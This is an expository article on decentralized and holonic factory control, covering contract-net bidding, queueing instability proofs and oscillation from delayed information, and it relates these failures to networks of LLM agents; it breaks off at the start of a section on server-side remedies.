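# Emergent Failures in Decentralized Factory Control and What They Teach About Networks of AI Agents

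## How factories came to be run by negotiating machines

Decentralized factory control runs a plant without a master schedule. Each machine, vehicle and part has its own control program, and these programs exchange messages to settle which machine will do which job, and when. Engineers began to design such systems in the 1980s. In the purest form, the programs are peers with no fixed superior. Manufacturing researchers call this heterarchical control, but a plainer name is flat control. Many of its characteristic failures are emergent, meaning that they come from the way the units interact, and an engineer who inspected each unit's program separately might find nothing wrong. Software developers have begun to connect programs that run on large language models in similar arrangements, so these failures now matter outside manufacturing too.

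### The trouble with a central plan

The simplest way to control a group of machines is to have one computer make every decision. Babiceanu (2005), in *Holonic-based Control System for Automated Material Handling Systems*, describes a cell at Virginia Tech where a single computer directs four processing machines, two robots, and various conveyors and measuring devices. A computer that holds all the data can look for the best schedule for the whole cell. But it responds more slowly as the number of machines grows, its software is hard to change, and if it fails, everything stops. The Virginia Tech cell suggests that central control can work for a small manufacturing system, although Bussmann and McFarlane (1999), in *Rationales for Holonic Manufacturing Control*, thought it practically impossible even at that scale.

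Larger plants arrange their controllers in layers. A model from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has five: factory, shop, cell, workstation and equipment. Commands pass downward, and each layer plans on the assumption that the layer below will behave as expected. If a lathe breaks down, its controller isn't authorized to send the waiting parts elsewhere. A report has to go up through the layers, a higher controller has to make a new plan, and the new commands have to come back down. By then the shop may have changed again. A rush order causes the same trouble, because it displaces jobs whose timing other jobs depend on. *A proposed structure for distributed shopfloor control* attributes the limits of layered control to the breadth, amount and freshness of the information it needs. Permanent changes are even harder to make because, according to Babiceanu, engineers have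 to shut the system down and update every layer.

The most ambitious attempt at central control was computer-integrated manufacturing, a 1980s project to join automated workstations into fully automated factories. Van Brussel and Valckenaers (2017), in *Design of Holonic Manufacturing Systems*, call its results "underwhelming". They blame the designers of the smaller systems, who had built in assumptions about the larger system that turned out to be false. Váncza, Monostori and colleagues (2011), in *Cooperative and responsive manufacturing enterprises*, recall that the unmanned "lights-out" factory worked well under known conditions but failed when something unexpected called for human judgment. All of these writers advocated a different approach, but industry did not abandon layered control. In 2005 Babiceanu still described it as the most common kind in use.

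### Letting the machines bid

The alternative was to make decisions where new information first arrives. *Part flow orchestration in distributed manufacturing processing*, a Purdue University thesis, describes a factory as a collection of intelligent machines serving intelligent workpieces, each making its own decisions. The hope was that the software would be modular, so an engineer could change one component without touching the rest. Upton's *The operation of large computer controlled manufacturing systems* is aimed at plants with more than about 50 dissimilar machines and very little central supervision. *An Architecture for Heuristic Factory Control*, by Parunak, White and colleagues (1986) at the Industrial Technology Institute in Ann Arbor, describes a control system for flexible manufacturing called YAMS (Yet Another Manufacturing System).

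The best-known procedure for dividing the work came from artificial intelligence. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, devised the contract net for networks of computers and demonstrated it on a simulated network of sensors that mapped road traffic. In a contract net, one unit, the manager, announces a task, other units bid for it, and the unit with the best bid becomes the contractor. Neither role is permanent, and a unit can be the manager of one task and the contractor for another at the same time. The bargaining terms are metaphors, since a bid is just a number or a short description that a program computes and sends.

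*A Distributed Scheduling Method for Computer Integrated Manufacturing* (Shaw, 1986) adapted the procedure to factories made up of cells, each a small group of machines under one computer. *A Distributed Knowledge-Based Approach to Flexible Automation* (Shaw and Whinston, 1987) describes a job in a plant with five cells. Two components go through separate machining tasks, one in Cell 2 and one in Cell 4. After they are joined, the assembled part needs a third task, which one of the cells has to take.

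Cell 2, as manager of the job, broadcasts an announcement. It contains a brief description of the task, the qualifications a bidder must have and the form a bid should take. In Shaw's version it also carries a deadline, and the time allowed for bidding, Δt, has to satisfy

Δt > 2*t*<sub>c</sub> + *t*<sub>e</sub>

where *t*<sub>c</sub> is the delay in sending a message and *t*<sub>e</sub> is the time a cell needs to evaluate the task. The factor of two is there because the announcement must go out and the bid must come back.

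Every cell that receives the announcement checks the task against a list of what its machines can do, and only capable cells reply. Shaw's bid is an estimate of how soon the cell could finish:

bid = processing time + waiting time + travel time

The waiting time is the sum of the processing times of the jobs already in the cell's queue. In the five-cell example, travel between any two cells takes the same time, so Shaw and Whinston have the cells bid only their processing times. Cell 3 bids 9 time units, Cell 4 bids 8 and Cell 5 bids 4.

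Cell 2 ranks the bids and sends an award message to Cell 5. In Shaw's scheme, the winner can start loading the machining program before the part arrives, and it includes the new job in its queue when calculating later bids. The part then travels to Cell 5, which does the work, and the job leaves the system. Processing has taken 13 time units, 9 for the longer of the two parallel tasks and 4 for the last one. The two rounds of bidding, award and transport take additional time. In Smith's original protocol, the contractor also sends the manager a final report.

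When a machine fails, the manager that gave it the task detects the failure, announces the task again and awards it to another unit, without anyone recomputing a plant-wide schedule. A broken lathe sends no bids, so it gets no new work. Shaw expected the failure of one cell's scheduler to disrupt only that cell, whereas the failure of a master scheduler would stop the plant. A rush order is announced like any other task.

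The inventors saw weaknesses from the start. Smith's units worked through tasks in the order they received them, so an urgent task could wait behind trivial ones, and Smith had no settled rule for when one task may interrupt another. Shaw noticed that a cell estimates its waiting time without counting other jobs out for bids at the same time. If jobs arrive in clusters, one cell may win several at once and finish them all later than its bids implied. Shaw proposed having each cell bid only on its most preferred task, in periodic cycles, though this made assignment slower.

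### Holons, and the return of the supervisor

A drawback of flat control is that no unit has information about the whole plant, so none can look for the schedule that is best overall. The book chapter *Holonic Manufacturing Systems* adds that such a system cannot guarantee a minimum level of performance in unforeseen circumstances, that its performance is very sensitive to the bidding rules, and that nobody can predict how an individual order will fare. *Heterarchical control of highly distributed manufacturing systems*, written by specialists in flat control, lists the potential for chaotic behavior among the approach's challenges.

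In the early 1990s engineers looked for a middle way between layered and flat control, and took their vocabulary from the philosopher Arthur Koestler. He had observed that almost every unit in living things and societies is both a whole and a part, as a family is made up of people and belongs to a community. He called such a unit a holon, from the Greek *holos* (whole) and the ending of "proton". In a factory, a holon is a control unit that acts on its own and is also part of a larger unit, often with a physical machine attached. A one-year international feasibility study led in 1994 to a full research project with more than 30 academic and industrial partners. Its members wanted both the predictable performance of layers and the resilience of flat control, and the designs that came out of this line of research brought back units with a wider view of the system. These are generally called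 supervisors, a term for any unit with authority to advise, limit or overrule several others. The two best-known reference designs differ on how much authority a supervisor should have.

*Reference architecture for holonic manufacturing systems* (1998), from the Catholic University of Leuven, presented PROSA, which is named for its four roles: product, resource, order and staff. A resource holon is a machine, vehicle or other scarce item together with the software that runs it and keeps its schedule. A product holon stores the information needed to make one type of product, such as the possible operations and their settings. An order holon manages one job. It gets the possible next steps from the product holon, then queries resource holons for what Van Brussel and Valckenaers call virtual execution, an estimate of when an operation would end and how well it would turn out. It then selects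 the best route it has found, by its own measure, and reserves time on the machines. The reservations lapse unless the order holon keeps confirming them.

The staff holon is PROSA's weak supervisor. It has information about more of the system than the other holons do, may run a central scheduling program, and gives advice that they may decline. Order holons try to follow the advice unless it has become infeasible or they find a significantly better solution.

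*ADACOR* (Leitão and Restivo, 2005) kept three of these roles nearly unchanged: product holons, task holons (PROSA's orders) and operational holons (PROSA's resources). The fourth, the supervisor holon, does more than PROSA's staff holon. It forms and coordinates groups of holons and draws up optimized schedules for the machines in its group, periodically or after a disturbance. Each operational holon has an autonomy factor, a number for how independently it acts. In normal operation the number is low and the holon accepts the supervisor's proposals. When a disturbance occurs, a set of rules computes a new value from the current one, the estimated time to recovery and the strength of a warning signal. This signal, which Leitão and Restivo call a pheromone after the scent trails of ants, spreads from supervisor to supervisor and weakens with each level. While the disturbance lasts, task holons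 can bypass the supervisor and allocate work directly with the machines by auction.

An older compromise, which Babiceanu calls modified hierarchical control, worked the opposite way. Neighboring controllers cooperate while conditions are normal, and the supervisor takes over when conditions change. This is an override, in which a supervisor's decision replaces a local one, either permanently or until a disturbance is over. Engineers have therefore disagreed about whether local units need a supervisor more in normal conditions or during disturbances.

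### What can go wrong

Six kinds of failure recur in the literature, and everyday English blurs several of them.

Myopia is choosing what is best locally or immediately at the expense of the whole system or later results. For example, a part might take the nearest free milling machine when that machine is the only one that can handle the next part in line. In *The control of myopic behavior in semi-heterarchical production systems*, Zambrano Rey, Pach and colleagues treat myopia as a direct consequence of full local autonomy.

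Oscillation means repeated swings in load or decisions that do not settle. For example, two identical ovens may have a display of queue lengths that is some minutes out of date. Every tray goes to the oven with the shorter displayed line, that line becomes the longer one, and the next trays all go to the other oven. Nervousness looks similar, but it means that plans change so often that the changes themselves harm performance. A press that receives a new job sequence with every incoming order may spend the morning swapping dies and stamp very little.

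In this field, instability means that waiting work grows without limit even though every machine has enough capacity to keep up with the work that arrives for it. In an unstable shop, the racks of half-finished parts get fuller every month.

In a deadlock, each unit in a circle waits for something that another unit in the circle holds. For example, two machines have each finished a part that must go to the other, and both stop because neither has anywhere to put its part down. In a livelock, the units keep moving but make no progress, as when two automatic carts meet in a narrow aisle, both back out, and both drive in again, repeatedly. A monitor that only checks whether the carts are moving would miss the problem.

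### From holons to language models

In *Go to the Ant*, Parunak (1997) defined a software agent as software with its own code, its own data, and the ability to start running without an outside call. Parunak counted it as an advantage that a hundred agents with ten behaviors each require programming only 1,000 behaviors but have some 10<sup>100</sup> possible combinations. With that many combinations, nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of what such a system might do.

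An LLM agent fits this definition. It is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. Developers connect these agents in three main ways, which they often mix. Agents can work as peers that send each other messages, which is flat control. They can work under an orchestrator, an agent or ordinary program that assigns work to other agents and collects the results. This resembles the role of a contract-net manager, but usually there are no bids and the superior is fixed. Or agents can share a workspace, such as a code repository or a task list, and coordinate by responding to the changes they find there.

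A factory remedy transfers to LLM agents only if the cause it removes is present and the conditions it needs are met. Resemblance between the two systems is not enough, because a holon typically computes its bid from a fixed formula and an LLM agent does not. For example, PROSA's reservations expire, which clears away claims on a machine that no live order still needs. The same rule is useful for LLM agents that share files if abandoned claims block work and agents renew their live claims on time. If an agent renews too late, its half-edited file will go to another agent.

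The evidence on both factories and LLM agents is of several kinds, with different strengths. The evidence on factories includes mathematical proofs, which hold wherever their assumptions do, and models of delayed information. Formal methods can establish whether a given layout of machines and vehicles can lock up. Simulations compare control schemes on identical workloads, but only for the shops they model. Reports from working plants show what kept working in production, usually without a comparison group. The evidence on LLM agents includes controlled experiments that provoke the failures or test remedies. It also includes logs and field reports from systems in use, which can show that a failure happened but are much weaker evidence of why.

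## Proofs that local rules can overload machines with spare capacity

Production engineers usually judge whether a machine can keep up by its utilization, the share of its time that the arriving work will take. If a part arrives every minute and needs 0.7 minutes of machining, utilization is 70%. A single machine can keep up at any utilization below 100%, as long as it never stands idle while parts wait for it. Hasenbein (1998), in *Stability, Capacity, and Scheduling of Multiclass Queueing Networks*, recalls that the same test once seemed sufficient for whole networks, so that an engineer could check each station separately and conclude that the plant had spare capacity if every station did.

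Kumar and Seidman (1990), in *Dynamic instabilities and stabilization methods in distributed real-time scheduling of manufacturing systems*, proved that when each machine in a factory follows its own rule for what to work on next, queues can grow without limit even though every machine has spare capacity. Each machine has an accurate, current count of its own queues, so this instability does not come from stale information, which causes swings of another kind.

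The rules they studied are sensible ones. A machine that makes several types of part often loses time when it changes from one to another, because someone has to swap tools or load a new program. Kumar (1993), in *Re-entrant lines*, a tutorial on this research, gives a limit on how often a machine can afford to do so. If a set-up takes δ minutes and utilization is ρ, the average time between set-ups must be at least

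δ / (1 − ρ)

With three-minute set-ups and 70% utilization, set-ups must start at least ten minutes apart on average for the machine to keep up. A clearing policy saves set-ups by keeping the machine on one part type until none of that type is waiting. A stricter version, clear-a-fraction, also requires the next type to make up at least a fixed fraction of all the parts waiting at the machine. Long queues then lead to long runs, so set-ups take up little of the time. Every clear-a-fraction policy keeps the queues at a single machine bounded. These policies also suit flat control because, as Kumar notes, the machines don't have to share information and the rule needs very little computing.

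The guarantee no longer holds when such machines send work to each other in both directions. Kumar and Seidman proved that some plants of this kind are unstable under every clearing policy, even if set-ups take no time. Capacity is lost to starvation, in which a machine stands idle because the parts it could work on are queued elsewhere. The queues can stay bounded from certain exact starting conditions, but a small disturbance may end this stability.

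### Two stations and four steps

The easiest case to follow is a production line from Lu and Kumar (1991), in *Distributed scheduling based on due dates and buffer priorities*. They were interested in semiconductor plants, where wafers return to the same machines for each new layer. In the example, every part visits station 1, then station 2 twice, then station 1 again. With one arrival per minute, suppose the steps are as follows:

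| Step | Station | Minutes per part | Priority at its station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | low |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | high |
| 3 | 2 | 0.1 | low |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | high |

Each station has 0.7 minutes of work per arriving part, so both have 70% utilization. A high-priority part interrupts any low-priority work at the station.

Station 1 favors the later steps, finishing parts that are nearly done before it starts new ones, while station 2 favors the earlier steps. Lu and Kumar proved that a line like this is stable if every station favors the earlier steps, and Kumar reports the same result for favoring the later steps. The instability comes from combining the two rules.

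Suppose that 100 parts are waiting for step 1 and the rest of the line is empty. Station 1 clears them in about 11 minutes and then handles only new arrivals. Station 2 is much slower, and its queue for step 2 lasts until minute 150. Because step 2 has priority, no part gets through step 3 before then. Nothing reaches step 4, so station 1 is mostly idle. By minute 150 there are 250 parts waiting for step 3, the original 100 and the 150 that have arrived since.

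Station 2 now puts all of these through step 3 in 25 minutes. They pile up in front of step 4, which has priority at station 1, so station 1 stops doing step 1. Station 2 then gets no new parts and is idle from minute 175 until minute 300, when station 1 finishes the last of the 250 parts. By then another 150 parts have arrived and are waiting for step 1, so the line is back in its starting state with 50% more parts.

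| Minute | Parts waiting for step 1 | Parts waiting for step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 0 | 250 |
| 300 | 150 | 0 |
| 525 | 0 | 375 |
| 750 | 225 | 0 |
| 1,088 | 0 | 563 |
| 1,425 | 338 | 0 |

The general formula takes only a few lines. Let *m*<sub>2</sub> and *m*<sub>4</sub> be the times for steps 2 and 4, and let *x* be the number of parts at the start of a cycle. Station 2 is busy with step 2 for *T* minutes, during which it must process the first *x* parts and *T* new ones, so *T* = *m*<sub>2</sub>(*x* + *T*). Solving this gives *x* + *T* = *x*/(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>) parts waiting for step 3. Station 1 then needs *m*<sub>4</sub> minutes for each of them, and one new part arrives in each of those minutes. The next cycle therefore starts with

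*x* · *m*<sub>4</sub> / (1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>)

parts. The factor is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in this example, and it is above 1 whenever *m*<sub>2</sub> + *m*<sub>4</sub> is above 1. In Kumar's own version, steps 2 and 4 take two-thirds of a minute each and the other steps take no time, so the backlog doubles with every cycle.

The backlog grows because steps 2 and 4, which belong to different stations, never run at the same time once either step's queue has run out. While parts are waiting for step 2, station 2 sends nothing on to step 4, and while parts are waiting for step 4, station 1 sends nothing on to step 2. The two steps therefore take turns as if they shared a single machine, which researchers call a virtual station. Each part needs 1.2 minutes of the virtual station's time, and a new part arrives every minute. The line can finish only 50 parts an hour while 60 arrive, so the backlog grows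 by 10 parts an hour, measured from the start of one cycle to the start of the next. In the first 300 minutes, each real station works for 175 minutes and stands idle for 125, although it would have to work for 210 to keep up.

*A Numerical Approach to Stability of Multiclass Queueing Networks* (2016) gives the exact condition for this line under these priorities. Both real stations must have utilization below 100%, and so must the virtual one:

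λ(*m*<sub>2</sub> + *m*<sub>4</sub>) < 1

where λ is the number of arrivals per minute. Clearing policies lead to the same cycle. Each station has only two queues, so when it has cleared one it can only turn to the other, and a better way of choosing the next queue would make no difference.

### Flows in opposite directions

This can happen even if no part returns to a station it has already visited. Kumar points out that two types of part are enough, if one goes from station 1 to station 2 and the other from station 2 to station 1. In 1992 Rybko and Stolyar published an example with this layout and random arrivals and processing times, so the effect doesn't depend on fixed timing.

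*Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Rybko–Stolyar network to two servers that run large language models for an online shop. A product search is a short task on server 1 and then a long one on server 2, while a customer complaint is a short task on server 2 and then a long one on server 1. In the paper's simulation, each server gave priority to the long tasks, and at 90% load the amount of unfinished work grew without bound. With the priorities reversed, it stayed bounded. The growth is consistent with the virtual-station calculation. Long tasks take up about 80% of each server's capacity, so if the long tasks on the two servers have to take turns, together they need about 160% of one server's capacity.

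Dai and colleagues also proved that such overload cannot occur if work flows between servers without cycles, provided that each server has enough capacity, uses it fully whenever work is waiting, and handles requests of each kind roughly in order of arrival. The proof still holds if a request returns to the server it has just left, for example to revise a draft. They therefore advise operators to avoid cycles between servers where possible. The proof does not account for the cap many operators put on how many requests a server handles at once, and with a tight cap some of these scheduling rules can fail even on a single server.

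Even without priorities, serving parts in order of arrival can overload machines with spare capacity. *Instability of FIFO Queueing Networks* (Bramson, 1994) proved this with networks of just two queues, one with a slow step and a quick one, the other with a slow step and many quick ones. The result disproved a conjecture Kumar had made in 1993. *Instability of LIFO Queueing Networks* (Bramson, 2021) gave unstable examples for the opposite rule, in which the newest arrival goes first. These examples need a particular pattern of arrivals, since last-in-first-out networks with spare capacity are stable when outside arrivals are completely random. Whether the four-step line is always stable with spare capacity and service in order of arrival was still unproven in 2016, though the calculations in *A Numerical Approach to Stability of Multiclass Queueing Networks* suggested that it is.

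### A supervisor at each machine

Kumar and Seidman's remedy keeps each machine's own rule and adds a supervisory layer on top of it. The layer works like this:

1. The machine follows its ordinary rule as long as runs are short and queues are moderate.
2. If a run of one part type goes on for longer than a set limit, the supervisor ends it.
3. If the queue for a part type grows beyond a set size, the supervisor adds that type to the end of a separate list.
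4. As long as there is something on the list, the machine takes its next part type from the top of the list.

In the four-step line, suppose a run is limited to 30 minutes and a queue to just under 50 parts. At minute 30, about 50 parts are waiting for step 3. The supervisor at station 2 stops step 2, and the station puts those parts through step 3 in five minutes before it goes back to step 2. Station 1 now has parts for step 4 while station 2 still has parts for step 2. The two slow steps can run at the same time, so the virtual station no longer exists.

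Kumar and Seidman proved that a supervisor of this kind stabilizes any policy. Although it overrides the policy, each machine can run its own copy using only the lengths of that machine's queues and of its current run, so it doesn't need a computer that monitors the whole plant. Engineers can set the limits high, so that the supervisor rarely intervenes but large backlogs build up first, or low, so that it interrupts often. Where set-ups take time, the run limit must be long enough that changing over doesn't use up the machine's spare capacity. Perkins (1993), in *Control of push and pull manufacturing systems*, instead modified clear-a-fraction slightly so that it stabilizes every system in the thesis's model, where parts arrive at set rates.

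Humes (1994), in *A regulator stabilization technique*, proposed controlling the flow between machines instead. A regulator holds back a burst of parts and releases them at a limited rate. In the four-step line, one regulator in front of step 4 would be enough if its limit were more than 1 and less than 1.5 parts per minute. At a limit of 1.4, step 4 takes at most 84% of station 1's time, which leaves enough for step 1 to keep up with new arrivals and keep station 2 supplied. Humes also derived an upper bound on how many regulators a plant needs, and the same bound applies to Kumar and Seidman's supervisors. A plant may therefore not need a regulator or supervisor at every machine, which matters for cost.

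### The limits of checking in advance

An engineer might prefer to check a layout before building it and add supervisors only where needed. This is often possible for plants with two stations. Hasenbein describes Dai and Vande Vate's exact conditions for global stability, meaning that the plant is stable under every rule that never leaves a station idle while parts are waiting there. The conditions apply to a simplified model that treats parts as a continuous fluid, and they amount to checking virtual stations as well as real ones.

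Hasenbein analyzed a line in which each part passes through three stations twice, and found that making a station faster can destroy global stability. This may be because a slow step releases parts gradually, while a faster one releases them in bursts. An upgrade that looks harmless when judged by utilization could therefore make a previously safe scheduling rule unsafe. Hasenbein identified the processing times that remain safe under any further speed-up, but only for this line. Fixed priorities were not always the worst case, so testing every possible priority order would not be enough to show that the line is stable.

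Gamarnik and Katz (2009), in *On Deciding Stability of Multiclass Queueing Networks Under Buffer Priority Scheduling Policies*, proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every network with fixed priorities and every set of starting queues, whether the queues will stay bounded. They showed how to build a network that simulates a simple computer with two counters, using Rybko–Stolyar networks to store the numbers. An algorithm that could always determine whether the queues stay bounded could also determine whether any such computer will halt, which is known to be impossible. The result holds even if every machine has spare capacity.

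This result is less discouraging for factories than it sounds. The proof relies on steps that take no time and on buffers that discard jobs when full, but few factories discard parts when storage is full. Gamarnik and Katz believed the result would hold without these assumptions but had no proof. The result also rules out only a single method that works for all networks, while an engineer needs an answer for just one network.

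*Stability of Queueing Networks and Scheduling Policies* (Kumar and Meyn, 1995) offers a test for that purpose. A standard optimization program searches for a formula, built from products of queue lengths, whose value tends to fall whenever the queues are long. If it finds one, the result is 1, and the line is stable under every rule that keeps machines working while parts wait. A result of 0 leaves open whether the line is stable.

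### From the model to the shop floor

The models assume unlimited room for waiting parts. The four-step line would need space for 250 half-finished parts by minute 150 and for 563 by the evening. A real plant would run out of racks first. Full racks would then block the stations that feed them, so the failure would appear as lost output or a deadlock instead of an endless queue. A foreman who saw hundreds of parts waiting for a six-second operation would probably also change the priorities by hand.

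These models also fix the routes. In a contract net, a part can go to any capable machine, and Shaw's bids include the waiting time, so some of the work might go to machines outside the cycle. This would help only if another machine can do the slow steps. The proofs settle neither case, and they give no estimate of how many real plants have the combination of routes, step times and priorities that leads to instability.

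Stable policies can also perform poorly. Kumar reports simulations of 90 randomly generated lines under four scheduling policies. In the 30 lines with 90% utilization, favoring the earliest steps gave an average delay of 164 time units, while favoring the latest steps gave 22, even though both policies are provably stable. Kumar described the performance of the stabilized policies as an important open problem.

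Some evidence comes from road traffic, where a green light corresponds to a production run. Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, simulated a clearing rule that is both optimal and stable at a single junction. When they joined two such junctions with traffic in both directions, the queues grew without limit under the same inflow. The lights stayed green for streets that were already empty, first for about 25 seconds and then for about 60, while cars waited elsewhere. To remedy this, they combined a rule that minimizes expected waiting time with one that keeps the queues stable. At high utilization, each rule performed poorly by itself, but the combination considerably reduced both the average travel time and its variation.

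## Models of oscillation from delayed information

Out-of-date queue counts make the load swing from one machine to the other, as it did between the two ovens with the slow display. This is a different failure from Kumar and Seidman's growing backlogs. The size and length of the swings depend on how old the counts are.

Metzler, Klein and Bar-Yam (2003), in *Efficiency through disinformation*, worked out the simplest case. Two identical servers each finish one request per minute. A client that gets a result back soon sends a new request to the server with the shorter displayed line, but the display is some minutes old. Two requests finish every minute, so two new ones go out, both to the same server. That server's line grows by one per minute and the other line shrinks by one. With a five-minute delay, the lines develop like this:

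| Minute | Line 1 minus line 2, actual | Line 1 minus line 2, displayed | New requests go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | server 1 |
| 5 | +10 | 0 | server 2 from now on |
| 10 | 0 | +10 | server 2 |
| 15 | −10 | 0 | server 1 from now on |
| 20 | 0 | −10 | server 1 |

At minute 0 the lines are equal, but the display still shows line 1 as ten requests shorter. Clients therefore keep choosing server 1 for another five minutes, until its line is ten requests longer than the other. Every choice is sensible given the display. The largest difference between the lines, in requests, is always twice the delay in minutes, and a full cycle takes four times the delay. A simulation with 100 clients gave the same figures.

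The number of clients affects neither figure as long as both servers always have work. With a long enough delay, though, one line empties while all the clients wait in the other. For *N* clients and a delay of *T* minutes, this happens when 2*T* exceeds *N*. The servers' combined output then falls from 2 requests per minute to 1 + *N*/(2*T*). With 100 clients and a delay of 100 minutes, the servers lose a quarter of their output.

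### The Huberman–Hogg model

Metzler and colleagues' clients all react to the smallest displayed difference. Huberman and Hogg, at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, had published a more general model in 1988, and they restated it in a chapter of *1992 Lectures in Complex Systems*, edited by Nadel and Stein (1993). Their agents are programs that share a computer network and choose which of its resources to use. For two servers, the model is

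d*f*/d*t* = *a* [*p*(*f*(*t* − *T*)) − *f*]

Here *f* is the share of agents now using server 1, and d*f*/d*t* is how fast that share changes. The rate *a* is how often an agent reconsiders its choice on average, and *T* is the age of its information. The function *p* is the share of agents that would prefer server 1 if they all chose now, using information from time *t* − *T*. If *p* is larger than *f*, server 1 gains agents.

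The preference *p* depends on the servers' payoffs, *G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub>, which measure something useful such as speed. Each agent's estimate of a payoff contains a random error with standard deviation σ. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, give the resulting formula:

*p* = ½ [1 + erf((*G*<sub>1</sub> − *G*<sub>2</sub>) / 2σ)]

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. When the servers are equally good, half the agents prefer each. When σ is small, the agents' estimates are nearly identical, so almost all of them prefer server 1 as soon as it is slightly better. Copies of a single LLM agent that read the same status page could be this uniform.

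In Huberman and Hogg's main example, *G*<sub>1</sub> = 4 + 7*f* − 5.333*f*² and *G*<sub>2</sub> = 4 + 3*f*. Server 1's payoff rises at first as more agents use it, as might happen if they share partial results, then falls as the server becomes crowded. Server 2's payoff falls steadily as more agents use it. The best allocation puts 75% of the agents on server 1, where the two payoffs are equal.

Whether the system settles near that point depends on the steepness of *p* at equilibrium. Let *s* be the number of percentage points by which *p* falls when *f* rises by one point. If *s* is below 1, small disturbances die out however old the information is. If *s* is above 1, the standard calculation for small disturbances shows that persistent swings begin when the delay exceeds

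arccos(−1/*s*) / (*a*√(*s*² − 1))

The table applies this formula to Huberman and Hogg's two servers. The unit of time is the average interval between an agent's decisions, so *a* = 1.

| Spread of estimates, σ | Equilibrium share on server 1 | Steepness, *s* | Longest delay at which the share settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62% | 0.7 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 3.4 | 0.57 |
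| 0.1 | 73% | 8.8 | 0.19 |

More uniform agents have an equilibrium closer to the ideal 75%, but they can reach it only with fresh information. At a delay of 1, the system settles if σ is 0.5 and oscillates if σ is 0.25. Making the agents more uniform can therefore cause oscillation at the same delay.

With σ = 0.25, the share begins to cycle regularly once the delay passes 0.57. At a delay of 10, Huberman and Hogg found chaos, meaning swings that never repeat exactly and that soon look different if the starting point changes slightly. The shape of *p* helps explain this. If server 1 is empty, half the agents prefer it. If it has half the agents, 97% prefer it, and if it has 97% of them, almost none do. When information is very old, the share roughly jumps from one of these values to the next, once per delay. When server 1 is nearly empty, one jump makes a small difference in the share more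 than four times as large, so small errors soon make the share unpredictable. During chaos, the system spends little time near the best allocation, and its average performance drops.

The equation treats the agents as a continuous population, so it had to be checked against simulations of individual agents. In simulations published in 1989, Kephart, Hogg and Huberman found oscillation and chaos when similar agents chose between two limited resources using obsolete information, and every agent ended up worse off. Billard (2013), in *Learning in Multi-Level Stochastic Games with Delayed Information*, credits them with showing that the equation and simulations agree. Billard also notes that researchers can't simply average many unstable runs, because the swings drift out of step and cancel out. Such an average could make an oscillating system look stable. The simulations support the equation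 as a description of programmed agents, but they can't show how often real plants meet its conditions.

### Parts that choose when to arrive

In the 1990s Duffie and Prabhu used a similar kind of feedback to schedule factories, in a method called distributed arrival-time control. Each part has a program that decides when the part should reach the machine, and the machine takes parts in order of arrival. A fast simulation of the shop predicts when each part would be finished. Every program then corrects its own part's arrival time, and the simulation runs again. The correction in each round is

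*k* × (due date − predicted completion time)

where *k* sets the strength of the reaction. A part that would finish too early moves its arrival back, and a part that would be late moves it forward. No program needs to know any other part's due date, because competition for the machine already shows up in the predicted completion times.

Suppose a part needs ten minutes of machining, is due at minute 100 and has the machine to itself, so it should arrive at minute 90. Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *k*, so the arrival time settles if *k* is between 0 and 2. Old predictions make the limit stricter. If the program adjusts the arrival time continuously but the predictions are *T* minutes old, the arrival time settles only if *kT* is less than π/2, or about 1.57, where *k* is now measured per minute.

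Now suppose two such parts are both due at minute 100. Whichever arrives first finishes ten minutes before the other. With *k* = 0.1, both arrival times move to about minute 85, so one part finishes at about minute 95 and the other at about minute 105. In every round after that, the early part moves its arrival later and the late part moves its arrival earlier, which reverses their order. The schedule never settles, but the arrival times stay within a minute of each other and the average completion time stays close to the due date.

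The arrival times stay bounded only if some choice of them can cancel the errors. Suppose a ten-minute part is due at minute 100, but the machine is busy with other work until minute 95. The part can't finish before minute 105, so it will be at least five minutes late in every round, and its program will keep moving the arrival time earlier indefinitely. A limit on how early a part may arrive would stop this drift, but the part would still be late. Even bounded arrival times can cause problems if the shop acts on each new plan, because constant reversals of order are a form of nervousness, which researchers have also measured in factory simulations.

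### Rewarding variety

In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1990), Hogg and Huberman proposed to remedy chaos by giving agents different strategies and rewarding the ones that performed well, so that successful strategies became more common. In their main example, the strategies differ in how far back an agent looks. Looking further back works when the load moves in cycles. If the load repeats every 22 time units and the newest information is 10 units old, an agent that looks back a further 12 units gets the load from exactly one cycle ago, which is a good estimate of the present load.

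Huberman and Hogg's chapter applies this to the two-server system with a delay of 10, which had been chaotic. The strategies added delays of 0 to 40 units. After a period of irregular swings, the system settled at the equilibrium it would have had with no delay, and it returned there after a disturbance. Strategies with extra delays of 12, 26 and 34 gained the most agents, which correspond to cycles of 22, 36 and 44 units. With a narrower range of strategies, the oscillation continued.

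Huberman and Hogg concluded that the variety itself stabilizes the system and that rewards are an efficient way to find a good mix. They also calculated how wide a fixed spread of extra delays must be for a given basic delay and reaction rate. A designer could therefore build in the variety from the start, but rewards can produce a suitable mix without anyone knowing the cycle in advance. However, rewards can only favor strategies that some agents already use. The model's rewards reflect current performance, and Huberman and Hogg warned that rewards based on past averages could have very different effects.

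Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents with this reward scheme and found that bursts of oscillation kept interrupting the equilibrium. Once the load is steady, old information is as good as new, so all the strategies earn the same. Rewards then no longer stabilize the mix of strategies, which drifts at random until it lacks the variety needed to keep the load steady. When the load begins to swing, some strategies again earn more than others, and the rewards restore a stable mix. In a test with 2,000 agents and three strategies, faster switching between strategies made the bursts shorter but more frequent.

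### Random rejections and false reports

Rewards of this kind require control over how the agents choose. In *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008) object that nobody has such control in an open network, where the agents belong to many owners. They look for remedies that the servers can apply by themselves.

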